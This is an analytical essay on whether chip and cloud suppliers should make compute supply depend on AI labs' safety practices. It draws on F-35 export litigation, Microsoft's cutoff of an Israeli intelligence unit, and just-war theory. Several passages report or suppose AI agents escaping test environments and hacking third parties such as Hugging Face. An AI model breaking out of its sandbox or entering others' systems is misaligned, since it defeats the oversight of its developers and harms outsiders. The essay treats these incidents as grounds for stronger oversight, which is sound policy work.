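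The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exemption. The government replied that withdrawing from the programme would harm national security and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. On 30 June 2025 the High Court ruled for the government. The International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* reports that the judges accepted that the parts could be used to breach the laws of war. But they held that such a sensitive and political issue was "a matter for the executive".

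The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal on 12 November, according to the court's press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). The campaign group GLAN points out in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the court found only that judges couldn't decide whether the exemption was compatible with the laws of war.

Britain has since become stricter about other exports. By late September 2026 it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences for items that Israeli forces could use in Gaza, according to *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026). Parts for the F-35 supply chain were still largely exempt, according to *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* (Eichner, 2026).

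The Dutch case concerned a warehouse in the Netherlands that sends American-supplied F-35 parts to several countries, including Israel. In 2016 the government issued a general licence with no end date, so exporters don't need permission for each delivery. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reassessed the licence and let the exports continue. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the government to stop the exports to Israel.

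The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that order on 3 October 2025. It held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, because judges must show great restraint in matters of security and foreign policy. But the minister had not applied the clear-risk test, so the court gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. If the minister found a clear risk, the exports could not continue. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that it therefore could not consider wider foreign-policy interests in the reassessment.

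Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire a week after the judgment. In November 2025 the Dutch government kept Israel excluded from the licence because it judged one month too short to tell whether the ceasefire would last, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). It made the same decision in mid-May 2026 and promised another reassessment within six months, according to its *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026). When the government announced its November decision, PAX's *Crucial victory* reported that no Dutch F-35 parts had gone directly to Israel since 12 February 2024.

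Britain acknowledged a clear risk but decided that its alliances mattered more, while the Dutch government could not weigh its alliances against the risk. Despite this difference, both countries stop direct shipments to Israel and let parts go to other countries in the programme. Some of those parts may end up in Israeli jets.

Suppliers who join a shared pool make it harder to cut off one user later. Britain faced this difficulty with F-35 parts, partly because of a system that the F-35 governments had designed themselves. A cloud provider could create the same difficulty by running a lab's risky training and hospitals' work on machines that it can only switch off together.

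### When new information should reopen a decision

The Dutch judgment depended partly on Article 7(7) of the Arms Trade Treaty. Under that article, a government that learns "new relevant information" after authorising an export is "encouraged" to reassess the authorisation, after consulting the importing state if appropriate. The European Union's rules encourage its members to do the same. The Supreme Court held that neither text obliges a government to reassess a licence. But once the minister chose to do so, the mandatory clear-risk test applied.

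The court's independent adviser, the procurator general, had taken the opposite view. He thought the treaty, the EU rules and the Geneva Conventions together required a reassessment when information about a clear risk emerged (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*).

The court's reading fits the word "encouraged" better, but it gives governments a reason not to reassess licences, because a minister who does so may have to stop exports that could otherwise continue. The incentive is strongest with an open-ended licence like the Dutch one. A two-year licence would have forced the government to make a fresh decision, with a full risk assessment, when it expired.

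### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. People in the unit described their ambition as "a million calls an hour", according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. A data centre in the Netherlands held the recordings, which took up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

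Microsoft had already looked into Israel's use of its technology that spring, after employees and the public complained. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did in other companies' clouds.

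After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that these records contained evidence supporting parts of the report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He also said some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

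Microsoft then disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for the unit. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and many of its other agreements with the ministry, including licences for Windows and Office. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company let the ministry offer evidence that its use of the disabled services had complied with Microsoft's terms.

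The withdrawal shows that a cloud provider can cut off part of a military customer's service without abandoning every other user. It also shows that a delay can give the customer time to move its data. Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the newspaper report, but the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied when CBS News asked about this.

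Lawfare reported that Israeli newspapers had quoted military officials as saying Unit 8200 had backed up its data and the army's capabilities were undamaged. Those officials had reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that analysts expected the unit's work to be briefly less efficient but not to stop. Storage is fairly easy to replace, but a customer that needed tens of thousands of linked accelerators would have found it much harder to move.

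It is less clear what Microsoft's headquarters knew before August 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. If local staff knew and didn't tell headquarters, the company as a whole had less of an excuse than its chief executive.

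Microsoft completed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews of its policies when circumstances change. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. These changes are sensible, but Microsoft decides for itself when new information is serious enough to act on.

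### A duty of reassessment for cloud providers

A cloud provider could adopt a stricter version of Article 7(7) that requires it to reassess a customer when it receives credible new information. Suppose a domestic lab is four weeks into a three-month training run on 50,000 accelerators. An engineer there tells the provider, with supporting documents, that the model has twice escaped its test environment and that managers have decided not to investigate.

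The provider should first decide, within a day or so, whether to pause the run while it investigates. It can preserve the lab's saved files so that the lab can resume if the warning proves wrong. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, two idle weeks would cost about $50 million. That is too much to spend on every anonymous rumour, but reasonable when the evidence is specific and the possible harm is very large.

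The provider should then ask the lab for its explanation, as Article 7(7) suggests and as Microsoft did with the ministry. It should ask only after deciding about the pause, because a lab that expects to lose its machines may copy the model elsewhere. A foreign customer suspected of surveillance may need only a short warning to move its data.

A full reassessment might take six weeks, the time the Dutch court allowed. The provider should apply a test at least as strict as the one it used when it accepted the customer. It should not weigh its own revenue or any stake it owns in the lab, following the model of the Dutch rule against weighing foreign-policy interests. It should still consider harm to hospitals or chatbot users, especially when deciding which services to leave running.

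The provider will often have little to go on, because its usage figures don't show what the model can do. Microsoft's records showed that the ministry was storing a lot of data, but outside sources explained what the data was. A provider would therefore need a way for the lab's employees, outside evaluators and journalists to reach someone with the authority to stop a run. It could also ask for more access to the lab's work, preferably through conditions agreed in advance.

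The provider should also reassess each frontier lab on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months and before any much larger training run, even if nobody has complained. Otherwise, it would have the same incentive as the Dutch minister to avoid a reassessment.

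## Making compute supply depend on an AI lab's safety practices

A cloud provider that reassesses a lab every six months can do little about a bad result unless the lab agreed to the consequences beforehand. The provider could write into the supply contract that the lab keeps its machines only while it meets certain safety conditions. In October 2026, the head of the largest chip supplier said publicly that he would cut off a customer on similar grounds.

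### What Jensen Huang said he would do

When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he answered, "It's a hypothetical, but yes" (*Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said he would talk to the company first, because Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies and there is a limit to how far it judges their use of its general-purpose technology. He also thought people were more worried about AI than they should be.

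Huang did not say what would count as unsafe, who at Nvidia would decide, or how long the conversation might last. A lab can't plan around such a vague condition, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Nvidia had kept its word. But he did concede that a lawful customer's conduct can be a supplier's concern, since a supplier who would refuse an irresponsible developer can't claim otherwise.

Jensen Huang had sounded more drastic in September, on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. If the labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). But he thinks the labs can contain their systems and should simply not release products that aren't ready. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also supported outside safety auditors.

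That same month, Huang told CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A supplier who assumes this risk is zero will rarely conclude that a lab is risking a catastrophe, though he might still act if the lab's systems kept escaping.

Nvidia already turns away many customers for other reasons. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* that the company drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that more than half of its earlier customers there lost their clearance. The article adds that Nvidia is building a team to vet AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and that it profits from selling the chips that this monitoring requires.

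In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). He was writing about companies that use finished models, and his brake would stop a model without taking any machines away from the lab that made it. But his reason, that users of advanced AI shouldn't rely on the makers' assurances, also applies to suppliers. In September he had supported embedded evaluators, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also proposed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

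### Elon Musk's condition for Anthropic

One large supplier has already announced a safety condition. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity. He reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI harmed humanity. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm (*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026).

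*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it. As the title suggests, Musk's opinion of Anthropic can change quickly. His company also develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models.

SpaceX can stop supplying compute to Anthropic without a safety clause, because either side can end their contract on 90 days' notice. Under the terms in SpaceX's share prospectus, excerpted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. This termination right is too slow as a safety measure, because a lab could finish a three-month training run before the notice expired. It is also too broad, because a careful lab could lose its compute for no reason.

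The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to end the agreement and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that SpaceX's deals with Google and Reflection AI have similar clauses.

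Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that SpaceX could first give notice in January 2027, before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's machines arrives. But ending the agreements would also hurt SpaceX, which makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). A supplier that depends so heavily on two customers may hesitate to drop one over a safety concern it can't prove.

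### Earlier proposals and what became of them

Three years before, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a more orderly arrangement in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the American government to make providers check, much as banks do, any customer whose project passed a set amount of computation. Providers can work out this amount from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a project using Nvidia H200s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it after about 70 million chip-hours, or two months on 50,000 chips.

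Under this scheme the provider would identify the customer's owners, ask what the compute was for, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim also suggested that if labs' voluntary safety commitments became law, providers could ask for confirmation that a lab was following them before giving it access. Providers would then be enforcing public rules instead of their own.

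In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, restrict the compute of those who break the rules. They judged that providers could probably tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute the customer used. But without seeing a lab's code and data, a provider couldn't verify that the lab had run a particular safety test.

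In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have turned part of this into law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. When a customer used enough compute to train one, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to:

- record the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
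- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly the machines the customer was using to train or run models

The bill required operators to have this switch but didn't tell them when to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their actual risks. Egan and Heim had accepted a version of this objection, since some smaller models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

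California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports dropped the duties on cluster operators. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their American example. The November 2026 export rule requires suppliers to look into data centres' large customers, but only to find Chinese ones. These laws require labs to describe their precautions and some suppliers to identify their customers, but they don't make a lab's compute depend on its precautions.

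### A contract with safety conditions

A supplier and a lab could agree between themselves to make compute supply depend on the lab's safety practices. Suppose a cloud provider rents 50,000 accelerators to a domestic lab for three years. The terms below are invented, but they borrow from these proposals and from the arms trade.

The contract first lists the events that trigger a review:

- one of the lab's AI systems enters a computer it had no permission to enter
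- the lab carries on with a training run after a test result at which it had promised to pause
- the lab misses a deadline for reporting an incident
- the outside evaluator loses the access the lab had promised

People can date and check each of these events, which they can't easily do with "harm to humanity". A trigger only opens a review, and the lab may have a good explanation.

Under the contract, before the provider switches on the machines, the lab gives it a safety framework and an outside evaluator's report on whether the lab's staff follow that framework. The lab then reports any incident to the provider within 72 hours and attaches the relevant logs. The provider can't rely only on the reports that California requires, because the state's 2025 law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The lab will be tempted to play down its own failures,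 so the contract treats hiding an incident as more serious than the incident itself.

A three-member panel judges the evidence, because the provider may own part of the lab or compete with it. The lab and the provider each choose one member, and those two choose the third. No member may have a financial interest in either company or its competitors. The panel has ten days to decide, which is too long if an AI agent is loose on the internet, so the provider may isolate the affected machines immediately. It needs one panel member's permission to keep them isolated for more than 72 hours.

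| What the panel finds | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| The lab reported an incident late or incompletely | Adds no capacity until the lab completes the report |
| An agent escaped its test environment but reached nobody outside the lab | Allows the next large run only after outside testers have tried to defeat the repaired safeguards |
| An agent broke into someone else's computers | Stops tests of that kind until outside testers can't get out of the test environment |
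| The same failure happened again after the lab said it had fixed it | Suspends the training cluster |
| The lab hid an incident or ignored its own promise to pause | May end the contract |

The lab can appeal within a week to a second panel with different members. The suspension continues during the appeal, because otherwise a lab could finish a dangerous run before the panel decides. If the lab wins, the provider refunds the rent for the idle machines but doesn't compensate the lab for lost business. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, the refund is $3.6 million a day, which should discourage careless suspensions without deterring justified ones.

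The provider is also not allowed to profit by renting the suspended lab's machines to someone else. Otherwise, in a shortage, it could suspend a lab on a pretext and sell the same capacity at a higher price, much as Palihapitiya imagined SpaceX doing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Dina reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in this: the testers needed to isolate the agents properly, and the software needed instructions on which ways of reaching its goal were off limits.

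Under the invented contract, the agents' break-in would be a trigger, and the provider could isolate the test machines the same day. The panel would ask how the agents got out and whether OpenAI was running other tests in the same way. It would want Hugging Face's logs as well as OpenAI's, since a lab may not know everything its agents did. If it found nothing worse, it would stop similar tests until outsiders had tried and failed to escape the repaired environment. OpenAI could keep training models and running ChatGPT, because one escape from a test isn't good evidence that the rest of its work is reckless.

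Further incidents could justify a harsher response. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a spate of them, including several hacks of third parties, according to Deccan Chronicle. If a lab told the panel that it had repaired its test environment and another agent then got out by the same route, the provider would suspend the training cluster. If the second agent got out by a different route, the panel would have to decide whether the two mistakes had a common cause, such as managers who rushed the tests. The British ministers who called Saudi violations isolated faced the same difficulty.

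The breach also exposes a weakness in the earlier proposals. Egan and Heim's checks begin when a customer uses enough compute to train a frontier model, but a test of a few agents may need very little. The contract should therefore cover everything a frontier lab does on the provider's machines. Such a contract still wouldn't have prevented the first break-in, because the provider would have had no reason to suspend the tests before the agents got out.

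Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, according to TechSpot. If Huang carried out his threat over a similar breach today, Nvidia would be judging a customer that had attacked Nvidia's subsidiary. Nvidia might be right to stop supplying that customer, but few people would trust it to be impartial.

### Objections to conditional supply

Knowing how to build and run computers doesn't qualify chip and cloud companies to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. They don't have to make that judgment themselves, because the contract can require a report from outside evaluators, much as a bank can require a surveyor's report before it lends money on a house. But AI evaluators lack the fairly settled standards that surveyors have, so a lab could pass a weak test and keep its compute, and people might then feel safer than they should.

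Suppliers' financial interests are a more serious problem. A supplier that owns part of a lab loses money by being strict with it, while SpaceX could be tempted to be too strict with a lab that competes with Grok. An independent panel would help in both cases, but not when a company supplies its own lab, as Google does, because the company could waive any condition it set for itself. Heim and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't escape oversight by calling their compute internal, but no private contract can ensure that.

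Antitrust law is another difficulty. An American company acting alone is mostly free to choose its customers, but competitors who agree to refuse one may be organising an illegal boycott. Suppose three cloud providers read the same evaluator's report and each suspends the lab. They are probably safe from antitrust claims if each decided separately, but much less safe if they discussed it first. Yet providers sometimes need to share information, because a lab could split a project among the three so that each sees only a modest job. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may prevent this sharing, and they want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

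According to TechSpot, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs call the agreement self-serving. Suppliers that jointly refused to sell to a lab could expect a similar suit, even if their motives were good.

Conditional supply could also give private companies power over research. A lab that finds security flaws in its provider's chips might keep quiet if the provider could cut it off for "unsafe" work. Narrow triggers reduce this danger. Publishing the panel's decisions would also help, because outsiders could see whether it treated similar labs alike. But suppliers already have a lot of this power. SpaceX can drop Anthropic without giving a reason. If it agreed to drop Anthropic only on listed grounds, it would have less power over Anthropic than it has now.

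Labs may move to less strict suppliers. This is hard to do quickly during a shortage, and a refused lab's chips may go to its competitors. But labs also spread their work among suppliers in advance. If a lab gets 40% of its compute from a strict provider and that provider suspends it, a run that would have taken three months takes five. The two-month delay may be long enough to repair a test environment, but the run still goes ahead, and the lab may rent less from the strict provider next time. Smith & Wesson similarly lost business when it alone accepted a code of conduct for its dealers.

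Nvidia could reduce this problem by requiring every cloud provider that buys its chips to impose the same conditions. Few providers could realistically refuse. This requirement would also bind much of the industry to one company's idea of safety, the outcome that people worried about private power most want to avoid.

### Safety conditions on exports to a rival state

The contract above covers a domestic lab. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, suggested that the United States should allow sales of its best chips only to buyers who accepted minimum standards. Egan and Heim cite this as a way to spread safety rules abroad.

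A safety condition on chip sales to China couldn't replace the existing checks on who will use the chips and for what, because a Chinese lab might contain its AI agents perfectly and still work for the army. The condition would also be hard to enforce, since outside evaluators might not get into the lab and an exporter can't take back chips it has delivered. A cloud provider could cut off access, but it would still need an evaluator that both governments trusted.

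### Supplier discretion, an industry standard or a legal duty

Huang wants to leave these decisions to companies and existing law. He told the Dreamforce conference in September 2026 that no new laws were needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). But existing liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. If a lab couldn't contain its experiments, someone would have to stop it before it caused harm, and Huang hasn't explained who would.

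| | Supplier discretion | Industry standard | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | Each supplier | Suppliers, labs and evaluators | A legislature or regulator |
| Risk of losing customers to laxer rivals | High | Lower if most rivals join | Low within the country |
| Companies that supply their own labs | Can exempt themselves | Can decline to join | Have to comply |
| Antitrust risk | Low | Highest | Low |
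| Time needed | Weeks | Months | Probably years |

A provider could voluntarily put safety conditions into its next contract without waiting for anyone, and the lack of a law is no excuse for leaving them out. But its competitors can undercut it, and it can quietly waive the conditions for its best customer.

An industry standard would make it harder to undercut stricter labs and suppliers. Dina reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter warning that competition discourages any single lab from slowing down. Huang told Klein that nobody forces the labs to release untested products. He is right that a lab can always wait, but if it waits alone it may lose business to labs that don't, and a supplier that is strict alone faces the same risk. If most suppliers required the same outside tests, a lab would gain much less by skipping them. To limit the antitrust risk, an independent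 body should write the criteria and each supplier should decide for itself whether a lab has met them.

A legal duty would do this more reliably, and only a legal duty would bind a company that supplies its own lab. It would have to be enforced. American banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, as Egan and Heim recount. A statute could also lock in tests that soon become useless, so it could require suppliers to obtain an independent evaluator's confirmation and be able to suspend service, while letting a regulator update the tests. It should also give labs a right to appeal, because a lab that every supplier must refuse cannot turn to another supplier.

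## Where the comparison between arms and AI compute fails

Jensen Huang says he would cut off an irresponsible developer, but he dismisses people who compare Nvidia's chips to weapons. The best known of them is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, an Nvidia customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei likened letting Nvidia sell H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

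Amodei expects AI companies to create a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes these as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can build things on their own, including weapons. At Davos he asked listeners to imagine up to 100 million people smarter than any Nobel laureate, all under one country's control, according to PC Gamer's *I think this is crazy*. He also said that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) separates the risk that AI systems develop their own goals from the risk that powerful states misuse AI. He wants export controls because he fears such states could use AI to impose totalitarian rule on the world. He also told Axios that cutting off the chips would provide "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly",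 as quoted by Finviz.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the comparison "lunacy" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, then compared chips to enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Huang thought that was a lousy analogy too, because Nvidia sells "a chip that they can make themselves". He said the same objection would apply to selling memory chips or electricity. He argued that China already had enough compute for anything Patel feared, since it has abundant power and can link more of its older chips together. He also argued that if Nvidia left the market, Huawei would grow, and developers around the world might end up building on Chinese hardware. He would rather have American and Chinese researchers talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for.

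Jensen Huang told a class at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). This is true, but most of those GPUs are presumably in gaming computers. One reader of the article replied that a GPU is like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory. By that estimate, 100,000 GPUs would equal a whole factory, and frontier labs use clusters of that size.

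Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute is also hard to reconcile with his claim in the same conversation that the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. If that is literally true, a shipment equal to 1% of America's compute would double China's. When Patel asked whether helping Chinese labs reach dangerous capabilities sooner was at least a potential downside of selling, Huang replied by describing the downsides of not selling.

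Amodei and Huang both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants the Chinese market. They are arguing about exports to a rival state. When Amodei compares accelerators to nuclear weapons, he must be objecting to the buyer, because his own company uses enormous numbers of accelerators and Nvidia has invested in it. Huang's reply that a chip is not a weapon would apply to any buyer, so if it were a complete answer, the supplier of a domestic lab would bear no responsibility for how its chips are used either.

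### Guns and food

Huang's remark about electricity is a short version of an argument that philosophers of war make about the civilians who supply an army. Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, holds that it is wrong to attack anyone who has not lost the right to life and liberty through their own actions. Soldiers lose it by fighting. Walzer thinks workers who make weapons lose it too, though only while they are at the factory, but workers who make the soldiers' food do not. Soldiers need weapons to fight, but they need food to live, as everyone does. First Things' *Fruit Trees* quotes a passage in which he calls power and water "very much like food" for the same reason.

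Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, points out that an army needs food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care to fight, as well as weapons. She thinks workers' liability to attack depends on whether their contribution is causally significant enough by itself and whether they are morally responsible for it, not on whether it is military. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, quote her examples. Someone who tightens screws on a tank engine or designs a tiny part of a gun does too little, but someone who drives a truckload of munitions to an armoury, or a truckload of protective clothing, might do enough.

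Walzer and Fabre are asking when a civilian may be killed. People can deserve blame for contributions far too small to justify killing them, so the thresholds in that debate don't apply to a chip company, but the disagreement is still relevant. For Walzer, it would count heavily in Nvidia's favour that everyone from hospitals to banks needs accelerators, while Fabre would not accept the chips' harmless design as an excuse in itself, since a uniform is harmless too.

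Fabre has the stronger argument. IG Farben, the German chemical company, made synthetic rubber, fuel and explosives for the Nazi war effort and also mass-produced Zyklon B, according to the New Lines Institute's *Preventing Industrialized Atrocity From World War to the Age of Automation*. Walzer's distinction separates the explosives from, perhaps, the rubber, but it gives the wrong answer for Zyklon B because pesticides, like rubber, are not weapons.

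Her threshold is vague, though, and Beebee and Kaiserman try to make it more precise by measuring how close each cause came to producing the result without the others. For example, a drunk driver might crash in light rain. If the chance of a crash was 90% given the drunkenness and 20% given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the rain 18%.

Likewise, a dangerous training run needs a lab that decides to do it and a supplier that provides the machines. The probabilities below are invented.

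| | Standard machines, many suppliers | Cluster built for the lab, few suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the run, given the lab's decision | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of the run, given the supplier's machines | 10% | 60% |
| Supplier's share | 10% | 67% |

When there are many suppliers, a lab will probably find machines somewhere, and the machines any one supplier rents out would probably have gone to somebody harmless. But few companies can build a huge cluster to a lab's specifications, and a lab that gets one will very likely use it.

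Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that no job is minor in all circumstances. A specialist who tightens a vital screw may contribute a great deal if no one else could have done it and the specialist noticed only by luck that it was loose. Carolina Sartorio, however, argues that nothing can be "more of a cause" than something else in any sense that affects moral responsibility. Frowe and Renzo, in *Introduction*, note that her view would undermine the claim that civilians contribute too little to be attacked. If she is right, a supplier also could not excuse itself by saying that its part was small.

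A supplier's knowledge may matter more than either design or share. Kelly, in *The Dissipation of Liability*, discusses David Rodin's example of a cutler whose knife someone else uses to threaten a victim. Rodin thinks most people would not say that anyone may kill the cutler, even to save the victim. Helen Frowe responds with the example of a government minister whose fraud leads to prison cuts and the release of a criminal, who then tries to kill someone. Money for prisons is about as generic as a contribution can be, but the minister knew that the fraud would endanger the public, and never having supplied a weapon would be no defence.

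### A cluster built for one lab

A single H200 chip is nearly generic, but a sale of computing capacity can be tailored to one customer. A provider may plan a data centre around one lab's next model, lay out the network to suit the lab's training software and sign a contract with the lab for all of the capacity. Another customer could use the building later, but the provider knows who will use it first and roughly what for.

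However, a product can be made for a particular customer without being made for a particular harm. Field kitchens and artillery shells are both made for armies, but only the shells are made to kill. The lab's cluster falls somewhere between them, because the model it produces may help both a chemist looking for a medicine and a terrorist looking for a poison, and the provider can't supply the compute for one use without the other.

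Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, reports Jeff McMahan's argument that people who pay taxes to a government fighting an unjust war are usually not liable to attack, because their taxes also support many worthy aims. A cloud provider with a thousand small customers could argue similarly that its data centre supports many worthy uses. That argument is much weaker for a provider that has built a cluster for one lab and, unlike a taxpayer, was free to refuse.

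Because accelerators are not designed to cause harm, their suppliers have a weaker duty than arms makers in ordinary sales. An arms maker should have a good reason to sell to a particular buyer, while a chip company can normally sell unless it has a reason not to. This difference mostly disappears for the provider of a dedicated frontier cluster and for an exporter whose engineers adapt a system for a police ministry. Both should check a sale about as carefully as an arms maker would, though they should check different things.

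### Harm that nobody intends

Most people who die from exported weapons die because the weapons worked as their makers intended. A seller can therefore usually concentrate on whom the buyer means to attack, though there are exceptions, such as when soldiers shoot down an airliner by mistake. But some of the AI disasters people fear are ones that nobody would want. For example, OpenAI had not planned to attack Hugging Face when its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's computers.

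A supplier's duty is different when the danger is an accident rather than deliberate misuse. An arms exporter looks for signs of bad faith because an officer who promises not to bomb hospitals may be lying. A lab manager who promises not to lose control of a model is almost certainly sincere, so the compute supplier has to find out whether the lab is competent to keep the promise. The lab has some reason to welcome this inquiry, since it doesn't want the accident either, whereas an air force that bombs hospitals has strong reason to hide it.

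A supplier's duty is to prevent harm, and accidents can kill people just as deliberate attacks can. The duty is therefore no weaker when nobody intends the harm, even though a careless person is usually less wicked than a murderer. People expect the makers of aircraft engines to take enormous care, for example, although nobody intends an air crash.

The arms model fits exports to a rival state much better, because Amodei's main fear is of what a government would do on purpose. But it omits the danger of a lab losing control of a model, which could happen as easily in China as in America. An exporter that is satisfied that the army won't get the chips has not addressed this second danger.

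### Companies and self-defence

A threatened state can appeal to its people's right to safety when it asks for weapons. An AI lab is a company, and a cloud provider that turns it away does not leave a population undefended. The provider therefore has less reason to supply a customer it doubts than an arms maker has when a threatened democracy orders missiles, and so a stronger duty to refuse a customer it has good reason to think reckless.

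The labs could reply that their lead helps with defence. Patel gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. He said Anthropic got there before any Chinese company and held the model back for a month while American companies repaired their systems. If domestic labs use their lead in this way, supplying them looks a little more like supplying air defences. But the argument doesn't apply to a lab that releases such a model as soon as it finishes training.

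The argument also serves only one side. Chinese hospitals and banks run flawed software too, and their patients and depositors have as much right to protection as Americans do. An opponent of exports would still have to show that the Chinese government would use the same models for aggression or repression.

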